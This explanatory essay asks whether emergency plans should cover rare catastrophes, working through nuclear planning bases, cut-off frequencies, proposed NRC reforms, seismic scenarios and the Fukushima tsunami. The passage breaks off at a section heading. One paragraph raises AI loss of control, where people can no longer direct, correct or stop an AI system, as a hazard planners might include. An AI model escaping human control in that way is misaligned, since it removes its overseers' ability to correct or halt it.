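# Should Emergency Plans Cover Rare Catastrophes? Planning Bases from Nuclear Accidents to AI Incidents

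## What a planning basis is and how rare hazards fall out of it

A planning basis is the set of accidents or disasters, with their size and timing, that an emergency plan has to handle. Governments choose one, openly or by default, whenever they plan for floods, epidemics, or accidents at chemical plants and nuclear power stations. That choice determines much of the rest of the plan, including how far the sirens carry and how many buses the county keeps on contract.

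A county planner may have money for one set of arrangements but several hazards to consider. Chemical spills happen on the local motorway every couple of years. A river flood as bad as the last one might come once in a generation. A severe accident at the nearby reactor, which analysts put at one chance in 10,000 a year, could leave several towns empty for decades. Buses and reception centres for those towns would use up money that could have bought pumps for the flood, and they would very probably go unused for the planner's whole career. The planner has to decide whether the reactor accident belongs in the plan and, if it does, how much to prepare for it.

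Nuclear regulators have written the most about this question, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. *The Hazard*, a chapter of the Government of Ontario's 2017 nuclear emergency plan, lists four elements of a planning basis: the types of accident, the radiation levels at which officials act, the doses the public might receive, and the distances over which to plan. *Planning Basis for Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (Smith, 2023), a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists three: how far out to plan, how a release unfolds over time, and which radioactive materials escape.

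These entries determine what operators and authorities must do. For example, because some releases could come quickly, US rules give a plant's operators 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show the need for one, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The design target for then alerting the public is about 15 minutes more. If the planning basis included only slow accidents, these steps could be much slower. Acting quickly leaves more time for protective actions, which reduce harm to the public: sheltering indoors, evacuating, or taking iodine tablets that keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid.

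### Outside the design basis, inside the plan

A facility also has a design basis, the set of events it must withstand. The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as one the plant must withstand without losing the systems that public health and safety depend on. Anything more severe is a beyond-design-basis accident. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies the term to possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

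Whether to design for an unlikely accident and whether to plan for it are separate decisions with very different costs. Designing for an accident can mean more concrete and steel in every plant, whereas planning for it might mean a list of reception centres and an exercise every few years. A more basic reason to separate the two decisions is that people outside the plant mostly need protection when the design has failed. According to the Government of Ontario, in a design-basis accident filters catch almost all the radioiodine, there is time to warn people before any release, and public doses would probably stay below the levels that trigger protective actions. A plan that covered only design-basis accidents would therefore mostly prepare for accidents in which nobody has to leave home.

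US practice reflects this to some extent. According to *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the NRC in 2025, regulators mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely. Emergency planning was one of the few direct requirements they imposed for coping with such an accident. They reasoned that several layers of protection already made severe accidents so improbable that public safety did not depend on reducing their consequences.

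Ontario's 2017 plan covers both kinds of accident but prepares for them unequally. Design-basis releases are the main platform for detailed planning: arrangements ready to run, with named duties, routes, stocks and exercises. For worse accidents the province adds some measures in advance, such as default evacuation orders and iodine tablets handed out beforehand, and otherwise relies on contingency planning, meaning lighter arrangements that let responders extend a response beyond what they planned in detail. Around the province's large power stations the detailed zone ran out to 10 km and the contingency zone from there to 20 km. (The province revised the plan in 2025. The Government of Ontario's *Provincial Nuclear Emergency Response Plan (PNERP)* (2025) rests on a new technical study that takes account of safety equipment added after the Fukushima accident, and it leaves zone sizes to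 site-specific plans.)

For people living 15 km from the reactor, the 2017 rules required officials to estimate the population of the local sub-zone, arrange radiation monitoring, and note which response centres lay inside the contingency zone and what might replace them. The rules did not require officials to designate extra reception or decontamination centres for these residents, or to add to the public alerting that already served the inner zone.

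The Government of Ontario's *Annex L PNERP planning basis background* explains the reasoning behind the split. Officials can use existing alert systems to tell people to shelter. An evacuation needs traffic control, decontamination, and housing from the first night, perhaps for months, all of which are hard to improvise. So the province based the size of the detailed zone on the distance within which modelled doses would warrant evacuation.

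### Where a rare hazard drops out

Risk analysts usually ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A hazard can be left out of the plan at any of these steps, or it can be included without any preparations for responding to it.

Some hazards never get onto the list. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, calls this a problem of completeness and says risk models leave out some contributors, such as how an organisation performs, because no method exists for analysing them. A badly run plant may well be more dangerous than a well-run one, but the model doesn't explicitly account for the difference. A rule can also exclude a whole class of hazards. *Emergency Planning Basis Analysis*, guidance for fusion facilities that draws on US Department of Energy orders, does not evaluate beyond-design-basis accidents caused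 by external events. These are events that start outside the facility, such as floods, or the earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima accident.

Analysts list other hazards but then exclude them as too infrequent. A cut-off frequency is the yearly probability below which they leave an event out. For accidents that start inside the facility, the fusion guidance sets it at one in ten million. More generally, a credible scenario is one that planners judge likely enough, or well enough supported by evidence, to plan for. Nourbakhsh reports that regulators have in the past interpreted "credible" as more frequent than one in a million (he gives no unit, though per reactor per year is the usual one). The term predates these numerical thresholds. When the US Atomic Energy Commission published the first estimates of the possible consequences of a severe reactor accident in 1957, nobody had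 the techniques to calculate its probability, but there was general agreement that it was exceedingly low. By 1962, the "maximum credible accident" had become a working concept for judging reactor sites.

The result of applying a numerical cut-off depends on how finely the analyst divides an accident, and better data will not fix this. Suppose a certain kind of meltdown has a yearly chance of five in a million. As a single entry, it is well above a one-in-a-million threshold. If the analyst splits it into ten equally likely variants, for example by which pump fails first, each has a chance of half in a million and all ten fall below the threshold. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards worried about a similar problem in 2007, when it reviewed a proposal to judge accident sequences one at a time. According to Nourbakhsh, the committee thought a curve adding up the risk from all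 the sequences would limit risk better.

A planning basis can also include a hazard only in a milder form. The 1962 siting rules postulated a substantial core meltdown but assumed that the containment building would hold. The siting analysis therefore left out the accident that would do the most harm to the public, a meltdown that breached the containment. By the mid-1960s, when much larger plants were being planned, the advisory committee had become concerned that such a breach might happen, according to the NRC history.

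Ontario's 2017 review is a more recent case, and the province openly explains what it did. It began with a station blackout, in which a plant loses its electrical power, followed by three successive releases of radioactive material. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the federal regulator, advised that it was reasonable to assume the operator could stop the accident before the second and third releases, so the province modelled only the first. That release alone rates Level 7, the top of the international scale. The underlying assessment also gave no credit for emergency equipment that stations added after Fukushima, so it was more pessimistic than the condition of the plants in 2017 warranted. Still, the province excluded two of the three releases from the planning basis by assuming that operators would succeed, in a scenario where serious failures had already occurred.

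Smaller modelling choices can reduce a scenario just as much. At the highest doses modelled in the same review, adults would need iodine tablets out to 33 km and five-year-old children out to 63 km. The province planned on the adult figure because a Canadian standard recommends using adult doses for planning and child doses for the response. It noted that it could extend the supply of tablets if children farther out needed them. The highest doses came from a set of nine model runs that used the weather of nine days in July 2016, and weather from other days might have given longer or shorter distances.

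Finally, a plan may cover a hazard without assigning it any money, staff or equipment. This is sometimes deliberate. Smith quotes a 1983 ruling in which the NRC's commissioners declined to require resources for every imaginable accident, and asked instead for a core of planning flexible enough to produce a reasonable response to very serious, improbable ones. That seems sensible if the core planning can in fact be extended to those accidents. Ontario's annex says that limited resources shape the planning, and promises that any actual emergency will get whatever resources it needs. The promise is presumably sincere, but it doesn't put staff such as bus drivers on call beforehand. An outsider reading the plan would have trouble telling whether a hazard has resources behind it, because it gets its own paragraph either way.

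### How rare is one in 10,000?

Whether any of these omissions matters depends partly on who is counting. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a severe accident at one site, $n$ the number of sites and $T$ the number of years. If accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{nT}$$

An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at a reactor site has about a 0.4% chance, or 1 in 250, of happening there over 40 years, so a county planner with one reactor can reasonably expect never to see it. For a national government with 100 such sites, the same 40 years contain 4,000 site-years, and the chance of at least one such event is $1 - 0.9999^{4000}$, or about one in three.

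| Yearly chance at each site | One site, 40 years | 100 sites, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

The old reading of "credible" set its cut-off at roughly the frequency in the bottom row, where even the national figure is small. The best argument for cut-offs is that, if the frequencies are right and the threshold is low enough, very little is lost by ignoring hazards below it.

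Independence is a strong assumption, because sites share reactor designs, suppliers and training, and one earthquake can hit several of them. If accidents tend to cluster, the expected number over the 40 years stays at 0.4, but the chance of at least one falls below 33% and the chance of several at once rises. That is arguably worse for planners, since a county that runs short of resources usually borrows from its neighbours. Ontario's planning basis includes accidents involving more than one reactor at a site.

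An accident-free record puts only a loose upper limit on the chance of a severe accident. The Government of Ontario points to more than 4.7 million reactor operating hours, or about 540 reactor-years, without an incident that put the public at risk. The chance of such a record would be about 95% if the true yearly chance of a severe accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and about 58% if it were 1 in 1,000. Experience on this scale can rule out a yearly chance much above 1 in 180 with 95% confidence, but it cannot distinguish between the rows of the table that planners argue about. The very small probabilities in nuclear safety come from models, which combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment into an estimate for the whole accident.

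### Four positions, and a hazard with no frequencies

People who have thought about the county planner's problem tend to give one of four answers. Some would leave out hazards below a threshold of probability or credibility, so that the money goes to emergencies people are likely to face. Others would plan for the worst case. The Citizens Environment Alliance's *Call for Public Safety*, for example, asks Ontario for evacuation zones of at least 20 km to match what happened at Fukushima. A third group takes an intermediate, graded approach, which keeps rare accidents in the plan but prepares for them in less detail as their probability falls. Ontario's contingency zone and the ten-mile planning zone around large US reactors are both based on this approach. The fourth group would stop choosing among scenarios and build capabilities, such as alerting, transport and medical care, that serve many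 disasters, including ones nobody listed.

Governments face the same choice with catastrophic AI incidents, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A planner deciding whether to include loss of control alongside floods and reactor accidents has the same limited budget and the same worry about wasting it, but has no yearly probability to work with. AI has no long operating record from which to count incidents, and no equivalent of the pump and valve data that reactor analysts use to build their estimates. Developers also replace their systems so often that a good record with one may be weak evidence about the next.

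Planners can't apply a one-in-a-million cut-off here, or a rule that less probable events need less detailed plans, unless somebody estimates the probability by judgement. The fusion guidance also requires a beyond-design-basis accident to be scientifically possible and not based on conjecture, a test that doesn't need a frequency. Planners could apply that test to AI, but much of the disagreement about AI scenarios is over which ones count as conjecture.

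## The case for leaving out hazards below a threshold of credibility

No planner can list everything that could go wrong in a county, because hazards such as reactor accidents and dam failures can also happen together. For each hazard in the plan, somebody has to estimate the risk, write arrangements and rehearse them, with money from the same budget that pays for flood pumps. People who favour a threshold argue that since every plan leaves something out, planners should decide what to omit by a written rule.

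A written rule should also lead two counties facing the same hazard to the same answer, whichever disaster was in the news when they wrote their plans. Residents who think the answer is wrong can dispute the planner's published estimate or threshold. They have little to dispute if the planner says only that an accident "isn't credible".

### What a one-in-a-million hazard justifies spending

The economic argument for a threshold rests on a break-even rule. Let $p$ be the yearly probability of the disaster, $L$ the loss that the plan would avoid if the disaster happened, and $C$ the yearly cost of the plan. The plan pays for itself if

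$$p \times L > C$$

$L$ is smaller than the total damage, since no plan prevents all of it. If an accident would cost 100 billion dollars and a good evacuation would prevent a tenth of that, $L$ is 10 billion. If the yearly chance of the accident is one in a million, the rule justifies spending 10,000 dollars a year.

| Yearly chance | $1 billion avoided | $10 billion avoided | $1 trillion avoided |
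|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Ten thousand dollars a year won't keep a fleet of buses on call, and it probably won't even pay for the analysis needed to decide whether the buses are worthwhile. I think the best reason for a cut-off is that below some probability, studying the hazard costs more than any plan could be expected to save, so the planner should drop it early.

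But under the same rule, a cut-off can't be stated only as a probability, because the threshold is $C/L$, which depends on how much the plan costs and how much harm it prevents. A one-in-a-million hazard justifies spending a thousand dollars a year in one column of the table and a million in another. The rule also applies to individual measures, and a single hazard usually calls for several. Suppose that listing extra reception centres costs 2,000 dollars a year and would avoid 10 billion dollars of loss. The list is worth its cost at a probability of one in a million, even though the bus contract is not. A planner who drops the whole hazard from the plan loses the list too.

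### From the maximum credible accident to cut-off frequencies

Early reactor licensing used a threshold without a number. Regulators asked for the worst accident that they could regard as credible, the "maximum credible accident", and judged a site by whether people nearby would be safe enough if it happened. The US siting rules of 1962 put this into practice with a deliberately harsh assumption about the reactor core and, as the previous section described, a generous one about the containment building. The accompanying technical document assumed that all of the core's noble gases, half of its iodine and 1% of its solid fission products escaped into the containment. Someone standing at the edge of the site for the first two hours then had to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. US guidance begins to call for measures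 such as evacuation at about 1 rem.)

This spared everyone from analysing every accident, and it gave applicants a definite test to pass. But F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety official, argued in 1967 that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones, and proposed comparing the frequency of each possible release with its size. Once analysts had learned to estimate such frequencies, regulators could replace "credible" with a numerical threshold. For example, the NRC's review plan for hazards near a plant, such as pipelines, explosives and aircraft, screens out events that have less than about one chance in ten million a year of causing a serious release. The limit rises to about one in a million where the estimate is clearly pessimistic.

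Numbers made these decisions easier to check, but most of them were about what a plant should withstand. The NRC had not adopted a similar number for emergency plans.

### The question the NRC staff left open in 1997

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff whether reactors with larger safety margins could have simpler emergency plans. The staff answered in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors* (SECY-97-020; Thompson, 1997). The paper covered new water-cooled reactor designs in which severe accidents were less likely than in existing plants.

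The staff began with the 1978 study behind the ten-mile emergency planning zone, the area in which authorities plan protective actions in advance. The study's task force based the zone on the consequences of a range of accidents, "tempered by probability considerations". It rejected probability, risk and cost-effectiveness as bases, partly because it was hard to say what level of each would be appropriate. It called emergency planning "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

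When the staff applied the same method to the new designs, very little changed. Design-basis accidents would not produce doses calling for protective action beyond about two miles, which alone might have justified a smaller zone. In the milder core melts, however, the chance of receiving 1 rem still did not drop substantially until about ten miles. In the more severe melts, the chance of receiving 200 rem, a dose at which people may quickly fall ill, dropped substantially at about the same distance. The earliest releases came about an hour and a half after operators recognised a severe accident, compared with half an hour in the 1978 study. The staff did not think the extra hour justified relaxing the requirement to warn the public promptly.

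Advocates of a threshold can cite this result. The new plants were less likely to melt down, but a meltdown would be about as bad as at an old plant. A method based mainly on the severity of an accident therefore gives the safer plant almost no credit. In the extreme case, it would require the same sirens for a reactor that melted down once in a billion years as for one that did so once in a thousand.

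Thompson acknowledged that the zone might shrink if planners excluded some accident sequences as too improbable. The staff thought the NRC would first have to decide the probability level, "if any", below which it would ignore an accident in emergency planning. It would also have to decide whether more safety in one layer of protection can justify less in another, and find out whether federal, state and local emergency agencies would accept the change. No company had petitioned for smaller zones, so the staff did not spend resources on resolving these questions.

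### Executive Order 14300 and the NRC's 2026 proposal

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, reopened the question by requiring the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(h) calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that reactor safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to that section in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule announced in July 2026. Existing rules use the term "design basis events" to decide which equipment must meet the strictest quality standards, but they contain no general criteria for choosing the events. Applicants have relied on a list that was written for large water-cooled reactors and fits some newer designs badly. The proposal would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis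 event", and a draft guide, DG-1454, would explain how to sort events into the two categories.

The sorting has three possible outcomes. A design-basis event gets conservative analysis and equipment built to the strictest standards. A beyond-design-basis event gets a lighter assessment, which the NRC says it learned is adequate from regulating station blackouts and failures of a reactor to shut down when it should. An applicant could also find an event non-credible and drop it, unless a regulation specifically requires its analysis. The existing rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns would stay, as would the requirement to assume a large release of fission products and check that the plant's safety features can cope. That requirement recognisably descends from the 1962 siting test.

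The frequencies that divide the categories are in a guidance document, DG-1454, and would not be part of the regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers this because an applicant could then justify a different approach without an exemption. This helps applicants with unusual reactors, but it weakens one of the main arguments for thresholds. A number in guidance is open to challenge, but it doesn't bind anyone as a regulation does, and the agency can revise it more easily.

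DG-1454 would apply its thresholds to initiating events, the events that start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a lost power line. It would supplement the thresholds with qualitative criteria. Applicants could use whole accident sequences instead, but calculating their frequencies would typically take a full risk assessment, which the NRC did not want to require of everyone. The new definitions would be mandatory for applications submitted 180 days or more after a final rule took effect, and optional for existing plants.

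None of this directly decides what goes into an emergency plan. In its notice, the NRC treats the planning zone as part of the emergency planning basis, separate from the design basis. It also describes emergency planning as a way to deal with a facility's remaining risk, including unknowns in its design and operation. But current guidance for small and novel reactors tells applicants to start from the events in their safety case when they calculate a planning zone, and lets them use likelihood to decide which to include. An event dismissed as non-credible in the safety case might therefore never reach the zone calculation.

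The proposal's emergency planning provisions would have a more immediate effect:

- The zone for prompt protective actions would generally have a radius of about 2 to 10 miles, where the standard for large reactors is now about 10. Reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power could have a zone that ends at the site boundary, and any applicant could ask for a case-by-case decision.
- Large reactors could use the performance-based planning rules that the NRC wrote in 2023 for small and novel ones.
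- The separate 50-mile zone for protecting food and water would disappear. Plans would still have to describe how to protect them.
- Applicants would no longer submit state and local response plans, but would have to coordinate with those governments and describe the contact.
- An existing plant could apply to change its zone once the state, local and tribal authorities concerned had agreed.

At the lower end of the NRC's range, a zone with a radius of two miles would have 4% of the area of one with a radius of ten. The NRC supports a smaller zone with studies done since 1978, which it says show that the original analysis was conservative. It also points out that evacuations can hurt people, so ordering one automatically over a wide area may do more harm than good. International standards recommend a zone with a radius of 3 to 5 km (about 2 to 3 miles) for urgent action before any release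 from a large reactor, which is near the lower end of the NRC's range. The comparison is limited, because that zone is for avoiding severe radiation injuries and the standards don't confine all planning to it.

Under the NRC's proposal, plans would have to describe suitable actions beyond the zone as well as within it. This makes the smaller zone easier to justify, provided that the people outside it can be reached in time. Distant residents would no longer be covered by arrangements that run automatically, and officials would instead decide during the emergency how to protect them.

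The proposal was not yet law in early autumn 2026. The NRC published it in the Federal Register on July 16 and set an August 31 deadline for comments, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The executive order allowed 18 months for final rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, which put the deadline in late November 2026. In October the agency finalised a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency calling that rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the order, which implies the July proposal was still pending.

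### How large an earthquake to plan for

Earthquakes make any threshold hard to set because a larger one is always imaginable and estimates become less reliable as the shaking gets stronger. *Selection of a Seismic Scenario for an EPZ Boundary Determination* (2026), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposes a detailed method for choosing which earthquake to consider. It covers small and novel reactors but not large water-cooled ones.

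The method doubles the ground motion that a new plant at the site must withstand. The institute based this factor on existing US plants. It estimated the shaking that would give each plant a 1% chance of core damage, and found values up to about twice the modern design motion for the site. The method also caps the result at a peak ground acceleration of 1.0g, equal to that of gravity. If shaking of 1.0g is more frequent than three in 100,000 a year at the site, the cap rises to the shaking with that frequency.

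The analyst then assumes that everything with at least a 10% chance of failing in this earthquake does fail, in whatever way would give the highest dose. The analyst counts on help from operators during the first 24 hours only if an analysis puts their chance of error below 10%. Based on these assumptions, the analyst calculates how far from the reactor people could receive 1 rem in the four days after a release begins.

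In the institute's example, a small reactor designed to withstand earthquake shaking of 0.25g is subjected to 0.5g. Of 50 groups of equipment and structures, 36 fail. The plant loses all electrical power, and every building except the reactor building is damaged. The average calculated dose nevertheless falls below 1 rem between 25 and 100 metres from the reactor. If the example is representative, a planning zone of several miles would be hard to justify for this reactor on seismic grounds, although the applicant would still have to examine other hazards.

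The frequencies look reassuring too. At the 11 existing sites tested, the chosen earthquake has a yearly chance of roughly 9 to 28 in a million. The institute divides this by ten to allow for the chance that the assumed damage actually occurs, and compares the result with 50 in a million, the core-melt frequency cited from the 1978 study. The case for dividing by ten seems to me weaker than it looks, because it relies on at least one of the required failures having a probability close to 10%. In the worked example, the toughest group assumed to fail already has a 10% chance of failing at 0.30g, so its chance at 0.5g must be well above that. The combined damage could still be improbable, because many things have to fail together, but the stated argument doesn't show that it is. This hardly matters on average estimates, since the earthquakes are already rarer than 50 in a million. On the pessimistic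 (95th percentile) estimates, two sites exceed that figure without the division.

The 1.0g ceiling has a different justification. At 0.3g, regional electrical power has about an even chance of failing, and at 1.0g it is almost certain to fail. Roads, bridges and communications towers would probably be damaged too, and emergency managers would be digging people out of collapsed buildings. The Nuclear Energy Institute concludes that sizing the zone for a still larger earthquake wouldn't meaningfully improve the plan.

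In terms of the break-even rule, this is a claim that $L$ becomes small because the plan would no longer work. That may be right for an evacuation by bus, but it is less convincing for measures that don't depend on roads or the power grid, such as battery radios or iodine tablets handed out in advance. An earthquake that would wreck the standard arrangements could be a reason to make different ones.

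### Ignoring very small probabilities

So far the case for a threshold has been practical. Some philosophers go further and argue that a rational person should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues against the standard view that one should multiply the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

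Pascal's mugging is a problem for that view. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You are almost sure that he is lying, but if the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he isn't outweighs the wallet. He can always raise the offer, so the view implies that you should always hand the wallet over. A planner could face a similar problem, because anyone who describes a sufficiently terrible disaster can make $p \times L$ exceed the whole county budget, and nobody can prove that $p$ is exactly zero. Monton's remedy is to treat any $p$ below some threshold as zero, so that the size of the promise or threat no longer matters.

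The argument supports having a threshold but gives little help in choosing one. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die in the next day, a risk people ordinarily ignore. Applied to yearly accident probabilities, that would put the county planner's reactor accident exactly at the threshold. Monton's threshold is around one in two quadrillion. A regulatory cut-off of one in a million is two billion times higher, so a planner can't cite Monton to support it.

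Critics object that small risks accumulate. Yoaav Isaacs, in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), argued that an earlier proposal of this kind would license arbitrarily great risks for arbitrarily small rewards. For example, someone who ignores every one-in-a-million chance of death will accept one to save a few seconds, and after 10,000 such choices will have run a risk of about 1%. A defender can answer that the person should judge the whole series together. But then whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how one groups the choices, and the defender needs a principled way to group them.

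Rejecting thresholds also has drawbacks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may recommend passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Pascal's mugging is an example of the first, and a strict threshold leads to the second. I don't think this debate settles anything about probabilities of one in a million, where ordinary expected-value reasoning works well if the estimates are decent.

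In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people tend to respond to how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which participants said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the possible harm was instead a loss of $20, the typical answers for the same chances were $1 and $18. If the public reacts to radiation as these participants reacted to the shock, it will demand nearly as much protection from a rare accident as from a likely one. A stated threshold helps officials resist that demand.

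Sunstein's argument, however, is for paying attention to probabilities, and under a cut-off all that matters is whether a probability falls above or below it. An official who treats one in a million as zero no longer distinguishes it from one in a billion. For a hazard with a large enough $L$, that mistake could do as much harm as the public's.

### What the discarded events add up to

A threshold applied to one event at a time does not limit how many events fall below it. The previous section showed how splitting an accident into variants can push all of them below the threshold, but the problem remains without any splitting. If an analyst properly discards 200 unrelated accidents, each with a yearly chance of one in two million, the chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is about one in 10,000. That is the same as the chance of the severe reactor accident that worried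 the county planner.

DG-1454's reliance on initiating events should limit the splitting, since a lost power line is harder to subdivide than a long chain of failures. The draft guide would also describe acceptable ways of grouping the events. But an initiating event's frequency doesn't include the chance that the event leads to a release. For example, a power failure might occur once in ten years and lead to a release one time in a million, while an earthquake might occur once in a million years and always lead to a release. The earthquake would cause releases ten times as often, but a threshold of one in 100,000 a year applied to initiating events would keep the power failure and discard the earthquake. The qualitative criteria might catch a case like this, though relying on them gives up some of the consistency that the threshold was supposed to provide.

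The better solution is to limit the combined probability of all the events left out. A regulator could set that limit at, say, one in a million a year and let analysts choose which events to discard. Analysts would have to list what they removed and estimate the probability of each event at least roughly. This would take more work than a simple screen, but far less than planning for everything on the list.

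### Who picks the number

The other serious objection is that people can choose the threshold to get the answer they want. The 1997 staff paper shows that the staff knew the ten-mile zone would stay if they counted all the accident sequences and might shrink if they dropped the improbable ones. Anyone who wanted a five-mile zone could easily pick the probability level that produced it and defend that level as the limit of credibility.

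The present reforms give some grounds for suspicion. Nuclear News reports that NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposed rule removes "unnecessary conservatism" to speed up the deployment of reactors. The agency's draft analysis estimates net savings of $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate. Those figures count savings to the NRC and the industry from the entire rule, and the thresholds are only a small part of it. The break-even rule rightly includes cost, but it also includes the losses that planning would avoid, which fall mostly on people who live near the plants. A threshold justified by savings alone could be far too high without anyone noticing.

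The industry's earthquake method has a subtler version of the problem. Its ceiling applies only if shaking of 1.0g has an annual frequency below three in 100,000. That limit comes from the range of frequencies the method produced at existing sites, where the highest was 2.8 in 100,000, so it can't show that those results are safe enough. The limit may still be reasonable, and it is below the 1978 figure.

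This problem isn't unique to thresholds. A planner who relies on unstated judgement can also arrive at the cheapest answer, and outsiders will have a harder time catching it. The objection does suggest some conditions for trusting a threshold. Regulators should set it before they know how it would affect particular sites, and should derive it from a level of risk they are prepared to defend in public. They should also publish how large the planning zone would be if the threshold were ten times higher or ten times lower. If the size barely changes, the exact threshold matters little. If the boundary moves from the site fence to ten miles out, residents have good reason to ask why the regulator chose that threshold.

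## The case for planning for the worst case

Suppose the county planner attaches rough costs to the hazards on the list. A chemical spill costs $1 million and happens every two years. The flood costs $100 million and happens once in 30 years. The reactor accident would cost $100 billion and has a yearly chance of one in 10,000. The expected losses are $500,000 a year from spills, about $3.3 million from floods and $10 million from the reactor. So 72% of the expected loss comes from an accident that the planner will very probably never see.

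People who would plan for the worst case start from calculations like these and object that a threshold can remove the most important event from the plan. But the accident's share of the expected harm depends on its frequency, and would fall below 3% if its yearly chance were one in a million.

They also argue that nobody can improvise a response on this scale. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a select committee's report on British emergency planning, gives two examples. In March 2020 the UK stopped testing for Covid-19 in the community, which one expert witness blamed on the government's failure to expand laboratory capacity beforehand. In 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed 300 airports in 12 European countries and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The committee thought that closure excessive and blamed it on poor preparation and too much precaution, which suggests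 that unprepared governments can also overreact.

Finally, some losses are permanent. A county that underestimates a flood can rebuild and buy more pumps before the next one, and most emergency planning improves this way. Trial and error doesn't work for an accident that empties the county's towns for decades, or for a disaster that destroys the government doing the planning.

### The wave that TEPCO calculated in 2008

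Advocates of worst-case planning most often cite the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an estimate of a very large tsunami in 2008, three years before one arrived. That estimate comes from Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023), and most of the heights below come from TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (December 2011).

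| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Original design basis, from the water level measured after the 1960 Chile earthquake |
| 5.4 to 6.1 m | Revised design basis, from a method published in 2002 |
| 10 m | Ground level around Units 1 to 4 |
| Up to 15.7 m | Projection by a TEPCO subsidiary, March 2008 |
| About 13 m | The tsunami of March 11, 2011, near the tide gauge |
| 11.5 to 15.5 m | Flood level around Units 1 to 4 that day |

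The tsunami destroyed the instruments that would have measured it, so TEPCO later estimated the 13-metre height from the flooding. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* gives an early estimate of 14 metres, which is still in circulation. The 2008 projection was for the highest water level, so the fairest comparison is with the flood levels, and the projection was very close to them.

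The projection was based on a 2002 warning from a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of ocean trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO ran trial calculations on that assumption but regarded them as hypothetical. The standard method, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, did not allow for a tsunami starting in the trench off Fukushima, and there was no agreed model of how such an earthquake would move the water. In June 2009 TEPCO asked the society to develop one. The design basis was still about 6 metres when the tsunami came 21 months later.

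TEPCO was in effect applying a threshold of credibility, counting an estimate only once specialists had agreed on the model behind it. That's a defensible rule for deciding whether to build a huge seawall, but it makes less sense for cheap precautions such as watertight doors or a generator on higher ground. TEPCO took no interim measures while the studies continued, and the regulator did not demand any, according to an account of the International Atomic Energy Agency's later accident report carried by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities. Units 5 and 6 stood about three metres higher than the others, kept one working generator and did not melt down, although both had already shut down for inspection.

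Japanese investigators and judges have disagreed about whether TEPCO should have acted. The chairman of a parliamentary commission wrote in 2012 that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. In July 2022 a court ordered former executives to pay more than 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent it. The Tokyo High Court later took the opposite view. The presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the 2002 assessment, but that it was not enough to justify rushing into construction work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittal of two executives final and held that nobody could have predicted such a tsunami from the 2002 projection, according to Newsday (2025).

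The courts were deciding whether individuals had broken a legal duty, which requires firmer evidence than deciding to move a generator. Still, the case is weaker support for worst-case planning than it first appears. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured a much wider area than the one considered in the 2002 assessment, so the projected tsunami height was about right but was based on a different earthquake. Utilities also run many pessimistic calculations that never come true, and people rarely write about those afterwards.

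### How plans changed after 2011

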